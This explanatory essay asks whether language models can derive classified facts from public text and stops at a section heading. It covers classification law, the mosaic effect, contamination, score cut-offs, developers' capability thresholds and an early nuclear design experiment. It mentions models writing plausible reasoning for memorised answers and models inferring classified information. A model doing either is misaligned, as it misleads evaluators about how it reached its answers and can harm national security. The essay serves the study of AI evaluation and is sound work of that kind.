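# Testing whether language models can derive classified national security knowledge from public sources

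## Classified knowledge, public sources and derivation

A language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text a user gives it. Developers gather much of that text from public web pages, books and documents, and many current models can also search the web while they work. Governments keep some facts secret, but public material often contains traces of them, and a model might be able to work out a secret by combining those traces. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that is now part of Google, published an early statement of this concern in a survey of possible harms, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The survey includes an imagined example in which a user asks for the biggest continuing security weakness at NASA, the US space agency. In place of the model's answer, there is only a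 note in brackets saying that it "discloses true classified information inferred from large-scale document analysis".

The exchange is fictitious. Weidinger and colleagues labelled the risk "anticipated", meaning that someone still had to establish how likely it was, whereas they labelled the leaking of private addresses and phone numbers "observed". They also put two different events under one heading. A model might give out sensitive information from its training text, or it might one day infer from scattered data a secret that the text never contained. They distinguished the two more clearly in their discussion of privacy, where they explained that leaks happen because a model works as a "storage device" for its training data, while a correct inference can concern a person whose private data the model never had. Cleaning the training text helps against leaks but does much less against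 inference, because there may be no single passage to remove.

### How a fact becomes classified

"Classified" is a legal status, and in the United States it mostly comes from an official's decision. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for that decision. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the Trump and Biden administrations retained the order, and it remained in force in August 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives supervises the classification system. Its director, Michael Thomas, wrote that month in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the rules, and he also signed a new ISOO notice on appeals under it.

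Four conditions must all hold before information becomes classified under Obama's order:

1. An official who has the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had someone produce it.
3. The information belongs to at least one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities of systems and installations.
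4. The official judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage also fixes the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

A weakness in NASA's security would fit the category of vulnerabilities. If NASA officials had found the weakness and classified it, a model that named it would have identified a classified fact. If nobody in the government had noticed it, the same answer would be just as true and perhaps just as dangerous, but it would not be classified, because no official had decided to classify it. The Department of Justice makes this distinction for requests under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency relying on the exemption for classified records must show that an official properly classified them, not just that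 someone could have.

"Derivative classification" is the official term for summarising a classified document, or copying a passage from it, and carrying the marking over to the new text. The term can be confusing because it has nothing to do with deriving a secret. Almost all classification by government employees is derivative. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which ISOO published the figures.

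Nuclear weapons information is the main exception to classification by executive order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category, Restricted Data, that covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Quist, a specialist in classification policy, explains in *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* (1993) that the Act itself classifies any information that meets this definition, without prior review by an official, on the presumption that release would bring "undue risk to the common defense and security". He notes in a companion chapter, *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1993), that the definition also lacks the executive order's condition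 about government ownership or control.

Lawyers and historians call this the "born secret" doctrine. Under the wording of the Act, a physicist with no government ties who works out such a fact from public library books has produced Restricted Data, even if she tells nobody. It is unsettled how far the government could enforce this against her, and the closest it came to a test was its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*. How the doctrine applies to a language model's output is even less settled. Quist remarks that it would generally be futile to classify information whose spread the government cannot control. Unlike the executive order, which requires an official to act before a fact becomes secret, the Act makes such facts secret until an official acts to release them.

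Much information is sensitive without being secret in either of these ways. US agencies use the label Controlled Unclassified Information for unclassified material that they must protect, such as tax records or some law-enforcement files. The label has its own executive order, 13556, and ISOO's *Report for Fiscal Year (FY) 2017* treats it as a programme separate from classification. Other sensitive material has no government label at all. A laboratory method in a biology journal may be dangerous if misused, and a model that explains it may do harm without revealing a classified fact.

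### The compilation effect

Suppose a museum is going to move a famous painting and wants to keep the date secret. The city announces that it will close the street behind the museum on the night of 14 May. A gallery in another town advertises that the painting will hang there from 16 May. The museum's café announces that it will close early on the 14th. Each notice is harmless on its own and none mentions a move, but a reader who sees all three can work out the date.

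This is the compilation effect, or mosaic effect, in which separate harmless facts reveal a secret when someone puts them together. Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. NASA repeats the rule in its own regulation, *§ 1203.302*, which defines a compilation as an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items. In the imagined exchange about NASA's security, then, the model's answer could have matched a secret even if every document behind it was lawfully public.

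Courts have accepted reasoning of this kind. The Department of Justice cites a 2017 decision about printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal texts. The government argued that releasing the printouts could expose national security information that no single document would reveal, and the court found the explanation reasonable. Anyone with a subscription can read Westlaw, but an outsider does not know which pages government lawyers chose to print. A mosaic argued in court may therefore include information that was never public, which a model using only public sources would lack. Quist's *Classification of Associations of Information* (1993) describes a related case, in which something harmless becomes classified because its link with something else reveals a secret. For example, an order for canvas is harmless unless the delivery address is that of a secret project.

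Specialists have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to classify compilations. Quist, who wrote under an earlier executive order, proposed that officials should not classify a compilation if the compiler has added nothing of substance. His examples are a table of road distances taken from public maps and an alphabetical directory made from a list of names, both of which a clerk could produce. He argued that if the items are public, an adversary can compile them too. He also relied on what classifiers call the keystone principle, which forbids dividing a classified whole into pieces that are all unclassified. Under this principle, if unclassified pieces can be assembled into a secret, someone mistakenly left a key piece unprotected. Finally, he reasoned that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage, releasing any number of them together does none either.

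The arithmetic is the weakest part because it assumes that damage adds up item by item, which believers in the compilation effect deny. Quist reports a puzzle from the literature in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, leaving it unclear how to treat a list of 23 or 499. The example also shows how items that are harmless singly can do damage together, since a complete list supports plans that a single location does not. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, warned its classifiers that production or shipping records too minor to protect singly could, in sufficient number, reveal totals that deserved protection. Its remedy was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

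The order now in force permits what Quist opposed, but his practical point still holds, because classifying the government's own compilation does not stop an outsider from making another. The outsider must still find the right items among millions and notice that they belong together, and that labour is what protects the secret. Weidinger and colleagues touch on this when they mention users who cannot get at information because they lack the tools to search for it. A language model reduces the labour, whether or not it can be said to reason.

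### Five ways to arrive at a secret figure

The Marrow Creek works is a fictitious army factory that sews tents. The army has classified its yearly output of 60,000 tents. A user asks a language model for this figure and gets the answer "about 60,000". The model could have produced this answer in at least five ways.

The model may have recalled a leak. For example, a former clerk might have posted the figure on a web forum that became part of the training text, and the model could be repeating that post. Models do memorise text in this way. Carlini and colleagues, whose work Weidinger and colleagues cite, sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and estimated that at least 0.1 per cent of the samples were word-for-word copies from its training data. Memorisation also increases with model size, which makes it harder to attribute a larger model's better answers to better reasoning.

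The model may instead have retrieved an obscure page. Its training text contained nothing about the plant's output, but it searches the web and finds a scanned county newsletter in which the plant's manager once boasted of making 60,000 tents a year. Finding that page may take persistence, and the army might worry about it more than about the clerk's post. But retrieval still belongs with recall, because in both cases the model only repeats an answer that a source already states.

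Joining stated facts is the simplest case in which the answer was not. A leaflet for visitors mentions that 200 tents leave the line each working day. The works calendar, on a different site, shows 300 working days. Neither source gives the yearly output, and the model multiplies:

200 tents a day × 300 days = 60,000 tents a year.

The conclusion is as certain as the two premises, and the only difficulty lies in finding them and seeing that they belong together.

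Inferring an unstated fact requires more judgement. Suppose there is no leaflet and no source gives a rate of production. A supplier's accounts show that it sold Marrow Creek 1.3 million metres of canvas in a year. A camping company says that a tent of similar size takes 20 metres, and according to a sewing manual, cutting wastes about 8 per cent. That leaves 1,196,000 metres of usable canvas, enough for 59,800 tents. To reach this figure, the model has to assume that an army tent is like a civilian one, that the works has no other supplier and that it used all the canvas that year. If the army's tent takes 25 metres, the answer drops to about 48,000. The result is an estimate, and its quality depends on assumptions that the model has to make without a source.

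Discovery adds new information. Suppose that the accounts are missing too, and that public photographs show only 50 sewing stations. An engineer builds a copy of one station, times the work and finds that a tent takes two hours, a figure that was not in any source she could consult. Fifty stations running eight hours a day for 300 days give 120,000 station-hours, enough for 60,000 tents. A model could do the same if it directed the experiment or controlled laboratory equipment. It could also discover something by calculation alone, for instance by simulating the whole production line from published floor plans.

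Joining and inference both count as derivation, because the model combines or reasons from what the sources state to reach an answer that none of them states. Recall and retrieval do not count. Discovery counts if it is a new calculation, however long, whose inputs all come from the sources. It does not count if it requires an experiment, because an experiment adds an observation that is not in the public text. An experimental result might be a greater achievement than derivation, but it does not show whether a model can extract a secret from what people have already published.

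How far discovery can go depends on the kind of secret. Quist's *Subjective and Objective Secrets* (1993) follows a 1945 distinction between operational information, which he calls subjective, and scientific information, which he calls objective. The strength of a new alloy is objective, and anyone with a sample and a testing machine can measure it. Commanders choose the date of an attack, so it is subjective and can't be found in a laboratory. Marrow Creek's output is mostly subjective. The engineer has measured what the plant could make if every station ran all day, but whether it did so depended on orders and managers, and to find that out she needs a document or at least a trace of one.

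Some cases are less clear-cut than the tent example. If the newsletter had given a figure of 5,000 tents a month, multiplying it by twelve would strictly be derivation, but a trivial one. If the leaflet's daily rate had itself come from a leak, the yearly figure would still be derived, but the leak would have supplied most of the secret. A model can also guess. It is unlikely to guess a five-digit number correctly, but it has a much better chance when the secret is a yes or no. Some secrets are of this kind, since Quist includes the knowledge that a thing can be done at all among the things a government may want to hide.

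The reply is 60,000 in every one of these cases. Nobody can tell from the figure how the model arrived at it, so a tester who wants to know has to control what the model could have read. In an early measurement of how much this can matter, Lewis and colleagues, again as Weidinger and colleagues report, tested a question-answering model called T5-11B and then removed every question it could have answered by copying a verbatim answer from its training set. Its score for exactly correct answers fell from 44.7 to 22.0. The test used ordinary questions and a model long since superseded, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems, but the method of removing what a model could have copied still applies directly.

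### Classified facts that are already public

Training text can contain classified facts that have been leaked. Under Obama's order, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the information, so the output of Marrow Creek is still classified after the clerk's forum post. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* that WikiLeaks, a website for leaked material, published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents without authorisation. A developer that collects text from the web may unknowingly include such documents, or the newspaper articles and encyclopaedia entries that repeat them.

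Publication abroad has the same effect. American classification decisions do not bind foreign ministries, journals or suppliers. If the canvas merchant's home country requires companies to publish their largest customers and what those customers produce, Marrow Creek's output may be in a public register in another language while the army still keeps it secret at home. A model trained on many languages could recall it from the register, and an American reviewer who searched only in English might mistake the answer for a derivation.

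The order lets an agency head reclassify information even after it has been declassified and released, provided, among other conditions, that the government can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention. Any copies it missed would then contain classified information that the government itself had released. Classification usually expires ten years after the decision to classify, or up to 25 years after it if the classifying official thinks that necessary, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources. The expiry date does not change if outsiders learn the information sooner.

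Officials also classify a good deal of information that needs no protection. Harper describes most classification decisions as subjective and says the State Department fairly often approves a document for release that the CIA then insists on keeping secret. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026) reports that an August 2026 Air Force notice linked outdated programs to high error rates and frequent overclassification among the hundreds of officials who can make original classification decisions. Some secrets are therefore trivial, and some were common knowledge in their field before they were classified. A model that produces one of these may have done no more than a well-read person would.

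## The argument from a crossed threshold to reasoning

Questions with classified answers can seem like a good test of whether a language model reasons. Developers train models mostly on public text, and governments try to keep classified answers out of it, so a model that answered such a question correctly would have had nothing to recall. By this argument, a model that reaches the passing score on a test with enough of these questions must have reasoned its way to the answers.

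No one appears to have published the argument in this form, so it is reconstructed here from writing on related questions. Administrators of classified computer systems discuss models that infer secrets, but they treat the inference as a leak. In a scenario on a Canisius University blog, a model approved for Secret material has its answers checked by another model approved for Top Secret material. If the checking model flags an answer as containing Top Secret information, the Secret model has become Top Secret, and its operators must take it offline and start cleaning the machine. They would have to do so whether the model had reasoned its way to the information or found it in a misfiled document.

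Classified questions are appealing because other tests have weaknesses. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) notes that a model may do well on exam questions only because its training included them or because it stumbled on a correct solution. Unsolved research problems avoid the first possibility, but nobody has an answer key for them. Classified questions seem to combine the advantages of exams and unsolved problems, since somebody knows the answers and the public supposedly does not.

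### The dispute over novel insights

In 2025 people argued over a closely related question on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write. Cole Wyeth had claimed there that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", despite how much they memorise. Abram Demski asked in response whether anyone knew of a model producing an insight that helped a scientific or mathematical project and was not available elsewhere. He gave one second-hand example. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a model for help, and it explained what was going wrong and suggested a different set-up. The set-up worked, and the chemist could not find the idea online, even knowing what to look for.

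Demski found such insights plausible because he thinks a model learning to predict text acquires a picture of the world "triangulated from diffuse information", which may contain things no text states. He cited an experiment in which a model that had seen only an unknown city's distances from other cities could name it as Paris, although he called the set-up artificial. The argument about classified answers depends on this kind of mechanism, in which no document gives the secret but many documents narrow it down.

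Wyeth asked for more than the classified argument requires. By Demski's account, he accepted that models can solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods, and denied only that they can do novel research. Multiplying Marrow Creek's daily rate by its working days is a standard method, so someone who shared all of Wyeth's doubts could still expect a model to find the yearly output. Finding it would not meet Wyeth's own test, which he described as "conceptual knowledge production". If passing a classified test shows reasoning, it may therefore be a kind that the sceptics never disputed.

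One case in the discussion closely resembled a test on classified knowledge, because a small group held the answer and the public did not. Google's AI co-scientist, a research system built on language models, had produced five hypotheses about a question in microbiology, and one matched a result that a team under José Penadés had reached but not yet published. One participant objected that if a system proposes enough hypotheses, one is likely to sound right to someone who already knows the answer. Another found a report that the team had published a related finding and had fed it into the system, and added that the organisers had chosen a problem they knew had a satisfying solution. A participant who disagreed replied that luck is a poor explanation when a problem is hard to solve but easy to check.

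Wyeth's count of zero is now out of date, since models have solved open problems in mathematics. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a January 2026 report in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe advances on all five optimisation problems they attempted, using a simple model at trivial cost. METR finds it puzzling that the technology has not sped up overall progress more. These results do not settle whether models can derive classified answers. Anyone can check a better solution to an optimisation problem, whereas for a secret the same small group usually has to set the question, judge the answer and vouch that it was never public.

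### Five premises

The conclusion that the model reasoned follows only if five things are true:

1. No text available to the model, in training or during the test, stated the answers.
2. The model could not have guessed the answers or found them by eliminating alternatives.
3. The examiners scored the answers correctly and gave no hints.
4. Reaching the answers took several steps that were not obvious.
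5. The score cut-off separates derivation from every other way of getting the answers.

### Was the answer really missing?

The objection to the premise of absence is that a fact can stay classified after a leak, a foreign register or a careless official has made it public. Letting a model search the web during the test adds to the problem. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers the tests and safeguards for a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, warns that such a model may find an answer online and score highly without working through the problem. OpenAI calls this contamination, and some of its charts show only models that could not browse.

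A model with its browser turned off can still recall its training text. A defender of the argument can reply that testers should choose facts that arose after the developer finished collecting that text. If the collection ended in March, it cannot include the number of tents that Marrow Creek sewed in April. This guards well against recall of the exact figure, but less well against recall with a small adjustment. If the clerk's leaked post gives 60,000 tents a year and the works runs steadily, a model can get April's figure of 5,000 by dividing by twelve.

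The other possible defence is to search the training text for the answers. This is difficult because the developer usually doesn't know the secrets and the government doesn't have the text. Even if they cooperated, a search for exact words would miss a paraphrase, a translation or a figure in different units. Cleared experts can also identify leaks their agency has noticed, but not those it has missed. These methods can give a tester evidence that the answers were absent from the training text, and a more thorough search gives stronger evidence.

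### Knowledge that was never written down

Sociologist of science Harry Collins and computer scientist Simon Thorne raise a different difficulty in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). They argue that much of what experts know at the frontier of a field is tacit and passes between them mainly in conversation, within small groups that know and trust one another. Language models learn from writing, so they have no access to this knowledge until somebody writes it down.

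Their main example comes from Collins's years among gravitational-wave physicists. He sent some of them a paper that radically criticised the orthodox design of their detectors and asked if they would follow it up. One praised the text, equations and figures and said the author knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all set it aside. Some had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognised the style and kind of argument from other fringe work. Little of this was the kind of knowledge found in textbooks.

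A second example concerns an early type of gas laser. People who built one from the circuit diagram would naturally stand a heavy component on the bench and connect it with a long lead, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component upside down, close above the electrode, which kept the lead short. They could build a working laser without knowing why the length of the lead mattered, and the explanation was written down only later.

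People with clearances also work in closed groups, and some of what they know may never have been written down, even in a classified document. If a question depends on such knowledge, a model may be unable to derive the answer from public text, however well it reasons. With most secrets of the Marrow Creek kind, by contrast, someone has recorded the factory's output in a ledger, the suppliers and the calendar have left public traces, and only a rule prevents the total from being published. The argument from classified answers works best with secrets of this kind, so a tester has to choose questions about them.

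Collins and Thorne also offer their own explanation of why models start to pass tests they used to fail. They illustrate it with the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host then opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, which has a two-thirds chance of hiding the car. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. A year or so later, models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think that people had discussed Fraser's version online in the meantime, and that models improved because of this new text or a correction that developers put in by hand.

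To support this, they invented a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had discussed, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, all of which recommended switching to get the car. They then explained the original puzzle to people and gave them the new version. They received 14 replies and excluded four as unsuitable. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car after an apocalypse.

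The contrast, though striking, is limited evidence about derivation. The question does not mention what the contestant wants, so the models that assumed the usual prize made no logical mistake. The people had understood why someone would mention an apocalypse at all, which takes interpretation more than inference from evidence. Developers have since replaced the models. For the glass doors, Collins and Thorne report no search of the training text to show that it included discussion of Fraser's version. They also expect models to handle the apocalypse version correctly once their paper has been read and discussed, so a later success would fit their explanation and its rival equally well. They concede that changes in design, size and training can also improve models.

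Their explanation is still a serious alternative to better reasoning when the newer model was also trained on newer text. If a model fails a classified test in 2025 and its successor passes the same test in 2026, better reasoning could account for the change, but so could a year of new articles, declassified files and forum posts. A tester could separate the two explanations by training the newer model on the older text, which is expensive, or by adding questions about secrets about which nothing new has become public.

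### Guesses, eliminations and hints

Anyone with the answer key can mark multiple-choice questions, but the options give information away. Suppose a question offers 600, 60,000, 600,000 or 6 million as Marrow Creek's yearly output. A model that has seen a photograph of 50 sewing stations can rule out the two largest numbers and guess between the others. If it answers correctly, it has relied partly on evidence and partly on luck, and it would have had no idea of the figure if the question had not supplied it.

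Eliminating options is a form of reasoning, and a model that uses public facts to rule out every wrong option has in a sense derived the right one. But if it uses general knowledge to rule out only some of them, it can still reach the right answer by guessing among the rest. Open questions reduce this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a model for writing software, describes how the company converted 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures into short-answer questions to make the test harder and more realistic. Grading written answers requires judgement, however. The canvas calculation gave 59,800 tents or about 48,000, depending on the size of an army tent, and an examiner has to decide in advance whether either counts as 60,000.

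Scoring these tests usually requires someone who knows the secret. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that experts at the Forum's meetings said it is difficult to make progress on nuclear risks without extensive expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum avoided this problem by studying the security of nuclear sites and materials, but that approach does not help with testing whether a model can derive a secret.

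Even experts make mistakes in answer keys. When OpenAI examined some of ChatGPT agent's low scores on ordinary factual questions, it found cases where the model's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the key, such as errors in Wikipedia. Outsiders can find and report such mistakes in a public key. If the key is classified, only other people with clearance can, and they may have learned the same mistake from the same document.

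Hints are harder to notice. Asking how many tents Marrow Creek sews reveals that it sews tents, and an examiner who replies "are you sure?" only to wrong answers reveals even more. An examiner can also supply the judgement the model lacks by picking the best of many attempts. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant described a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez for which language models had proposed an interesting conjecture and an elegant proof. The models had also written many wrong proofs, and the human authors had selected the good one. The participant thought the model deserved part of the credit, which seems fair. But if an examiner with the answer key selects the answer, the model may deserve little credit.

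Testers can deal with most of this through ordinary experimental controls. They can settle the questions in advance, have someone who does not know the answers question the model, and give the scorer only the final replies. They can also give the same questions to well-read people without clearances. If they do nearly as well as the model, the wording of the questions or common knowledge probably accounts for much of the model's score.

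### How many steps, and to whom they are obvious

Multiplying a monthly output by twelve is too simple to be important evidence of reasoning, so the argument depends on answers that take several steps. Testers sometimes require this. OpenAI's harder exercises on breaking into computer systems must involve a chain of two or more steps and must not be solvable by copying textbook examples. An in-house expert judges how much skill each exercise requires.

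With classified questions, the judge is likely to be a cleared expert, who is in a poor position to say how obvious an answer is. Because she already knows the answer, she may think it is easier to derive than it is. If she has spent her career inside a secret project, she may instead not realise that people outside regard the same fact as common knowledge. It would be better to give capable people without clearances the same public sources and measure how many reach the answer and how long they take.

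If a model has triangulated a fact during training, as Demski suggests it might, it may answer at once, with no intermediate steps to inspect. The answer would still be a derivation, because it would depend on many scattered sources, none of which states it. Derivation then depends on how many separate pieces of evidence the answer needs, and a tester can check this only by controlling what the model reads. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for this check, because a model can write a plausible chain of steps for an answer it memorized.

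### What 24 out of 40 would show

Consider an invented test with 40 questions, each with four options, and a cut-off of 24 correct answers. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each question right, and its success on one question does not affect the others, then its chance of getting exactly *k* right is

C(40, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(40 − *k*),

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 40. Adding up the results for every *k* from 24 to 40 gives the chance of a pass.

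A model that guesses at random has a *p* of 0.25 and about a 3 in a million chance of passing. But a model that can always rule out two of the four options, and guesses between the other two, has a *p* of 0.5 and passes about 13 per cent of the time.

A pass is evidence of reasoning only if a model that reasons would pass more often than a model that does something else. Suppose a reasoning model would pass 80 per cent of the time, which is roughly what happens if it has a 65 per cent chance of getting each question right. Suppose also that a model would pass half of the time if some of the answers had leaked into its training text. Dividing 80 per cent by 50 per cent shows that a pass favours reasoning over leaked answers by a factor of 1.6.

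| How the model gets its answers | Chance of a pass | How far a pass favours reasoning over it |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3 in a million | about 280,000 to 1 |
| Eliminating two options, then guessing | 13% | 6 to 1 |
| Leaked answers | 50% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Reasoning | 80% | – |

A pass therefore rules out random guessing, but it is only moderate evidence against elimination and very little evidence against leakage. The 50 per cent chance of passing through leakage does not require a large leak. If the model has seen 7 of the answers and can eliminate two options on each of the other 33 questions, it needs to get at least 17 of those 33 right, and the chance of that is exactly one half.

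The tester still has to combine these ratios with her prior probabilities. Suppose she gives reasoning a probability of 20 per cent, and elimination and leakage 40 per cent each. After a pass, the probabilities become about 39 per cent for reasoning, 48 per cent for leakage and 13 per cent for elimination. She should be almost twice as confident in reasoning as before, but still think leakage is more likely.

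Raising the cut-off makes a model less likely to pass by elimination. At 28 correct answers, the eliminating model passes less than 1 per cent of the time, and a pass favours reasoning over elimination by nearly 40 to 1. But the reasoning model now passes only about 31 per cent of the time, so the test would usually miss the ability it was meant to find. A higher cut-off also doesn't protect against a large leak, because a model that has read the whole answer key can score 40.

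The calculation favors the test by assuming that the questions are independent. If they instead come in ten groups of four, and each group depends on a single fact, a model might get all four questions in a group right or all four wrong. The eliminating model then needs to guess only six of the ten groups correctly. It passes about 38 per cent of the time, and the advantage of reasoning over elimination drops from 6:1 to about 2:1. A classified test might easily have this structure, since the experts who write it work on a limited number of subjects.

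Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Testers let a model try many times to see its best performance, as part of what they call elicitation. For its professional-level hacking exercises, OpenAI reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. That is reasonable when each exercise contains a hidden code that proves the break-in worked. But on a four-option question, random guessing would succeed at least once in 12 attempts 97 per cent of the time. Taking the best of five independent runs of the whole invented test would raise the eliminating model's chance of a pass from 13 per cent to about 51 per cent.

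### A cut-off is not a capability threshold

News that a model has "crossed a threshold" may mean that it reached a score cut-off on a particular test or that it crossed a capability threshold, which is a level of ability named in a developer's safety policy. A capability threshold triggers extra safeguards when a model reaches it or when the developer cannot rule out that it has. The argument for reasoning becomes much weaker if someone mistakes a capability threshold for a score cut-off.

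OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to attacks on a large scale, by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting important weaknesses in software. Both definitions concern what somebody could do with the model, so a model that helped a novice only by finding and explaining published papers very well could meet the biological one without deriving anything.

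The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, recommends much the same focus in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. It says an evaluation has to establish what risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has, and it suggests measures including changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise required. For this purpose, it makes little difference whether a dangerous answer came from an obscure document or a chain of inferences, so a test built to detect added risk may not be designed to tell them apart.

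Cut-off scores do inform decisions about thresholds. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models look for errors in laboratory procedures that scientists wrote out from their own work and that are not available online. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 specialists with doctorates and uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 per cent, as an indicative mark. A model that scores above this mark outperforms most of the specialists on these questions, which is useful to know when judging risk. But OpenAI based the mark on human performance and was not trying to find the score at which recall stops being a credible explanation.

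### Thresholds declared as a precaution

Developers may also treat a model as above a threshold without having found that it is. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used almost the same wording about GPT-5 the following month. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, who could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent had this ability but thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

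OpenAI began planning for its High threshold in cybersecurity before it had a model that met the tests for it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on one hacking exercise rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High.

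GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this field. According to the model's card, OpenAI had studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from beginning to end, and operating consistently. It chose one benchmark for each skill and set "canary thresholds", score cut-offs meant as an early warning. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

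OpenAI concluded only that it could no longer rule out the model having the High ability. It describes success on all three benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient", because the exercises leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. For example, the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt the intruder, and they contain less clutter than networks in daily use. The model may also be only slightly better than the previous one, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for High. On the benchmark for consistency, the two models scored 87 and 90 per cent over 34 exercises, a gap of about one exercise.

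Some retellings left out this caution. Fortune (2026) quotes both the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". A reader who saw only the post would take the "high" rating for a test result.

Some of OpenAI's scoring rules also deliberately make a declaration more likely. Safety training may lead a model to refuse biology questions that it could answer, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but it would invalidate the inference from a crossed threshold to reasoning. GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30 per cent of the questions on one biology test. At that rate a model would refuse 12 of the 40 questions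 in the invented test. If the scorer counted all 12 as correct and the model eliminated two options on each of the rest, it would pass about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if it had answered all 40.

The results behind a declaration can also be mixed. OpenAI's models did better than the median expert on a set of virology questions but worse on the 108 questions about laboratory procedures. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology. It regards its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, more training or longer attempts might improve the results.

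A precautionary declaration is weak evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, for the same reason that a pass is weak evidence against leakage. Suppose that a careful developer would make the declaration for 90 per cent of models that have the ability and for 60 per cent of those that do not, because its tests leave so much uncertainty. The declaration is then only 1.5 times as likely for a model with the ability as for one without it. The more careful the developer is, the more often it will make the declaration for models that lack the ability, and the less an outsider can learn from it.

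In cybersecurity, even a firm finding that a model had the High ability would be poor evidence that it can derive secrets from public sources. A model can find a weakness in a program by running it, changing the input and watching what happens. Each trial gives it an observation that was in no document, and a model restricted to public sources would not have such observations.

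## What people without clearances have derived

People tried to work out secrets from public material long before language models existed. Three American attempts, all concerning nuclear weapons, are well documented: a laboratory experiment in the 1960s, a student's paper in 1976 and a magazine article in 1979. They give some idea of what able outsiders can do, and they show how hard it is to establish afterwards where an answer came from and whether it was right.

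### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested its first bomb in 1960, US analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further states would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment on one part of this problem. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes the operating rules. The experiment was meant to find out whether a few well-trained people, with modest effort and no contact with classified information, could design a credible nuclear explosive. The explosive had to have a "militarily significant yield", which the laboratory never defined more precisely.

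David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who both completed physics doctorates in 1964, started half-time that May. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken only one semester of it. They spent about three person-years on the project over two and a half years.

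All three men technically held clearances, because the born secret doctrine covered their own design work and the laboratory had to clear them to handle their own notes. The rules still required them to avoid everyone else's secrets. Someone suggested the marking "Unclassified-Restricted Data" for the project when Dobson and Selden later gave briefings on it.

The team knew that a bomb could be built, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known, and they could read two decades of later publications. They divided their progress into three stages of understanding and said that a 1960 report by the National Planning Association, a private research group, had already reached the first. The later stages required their own calculations, so the final design combined published information with results they had worked out themselves.

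### What the laboratory told the team

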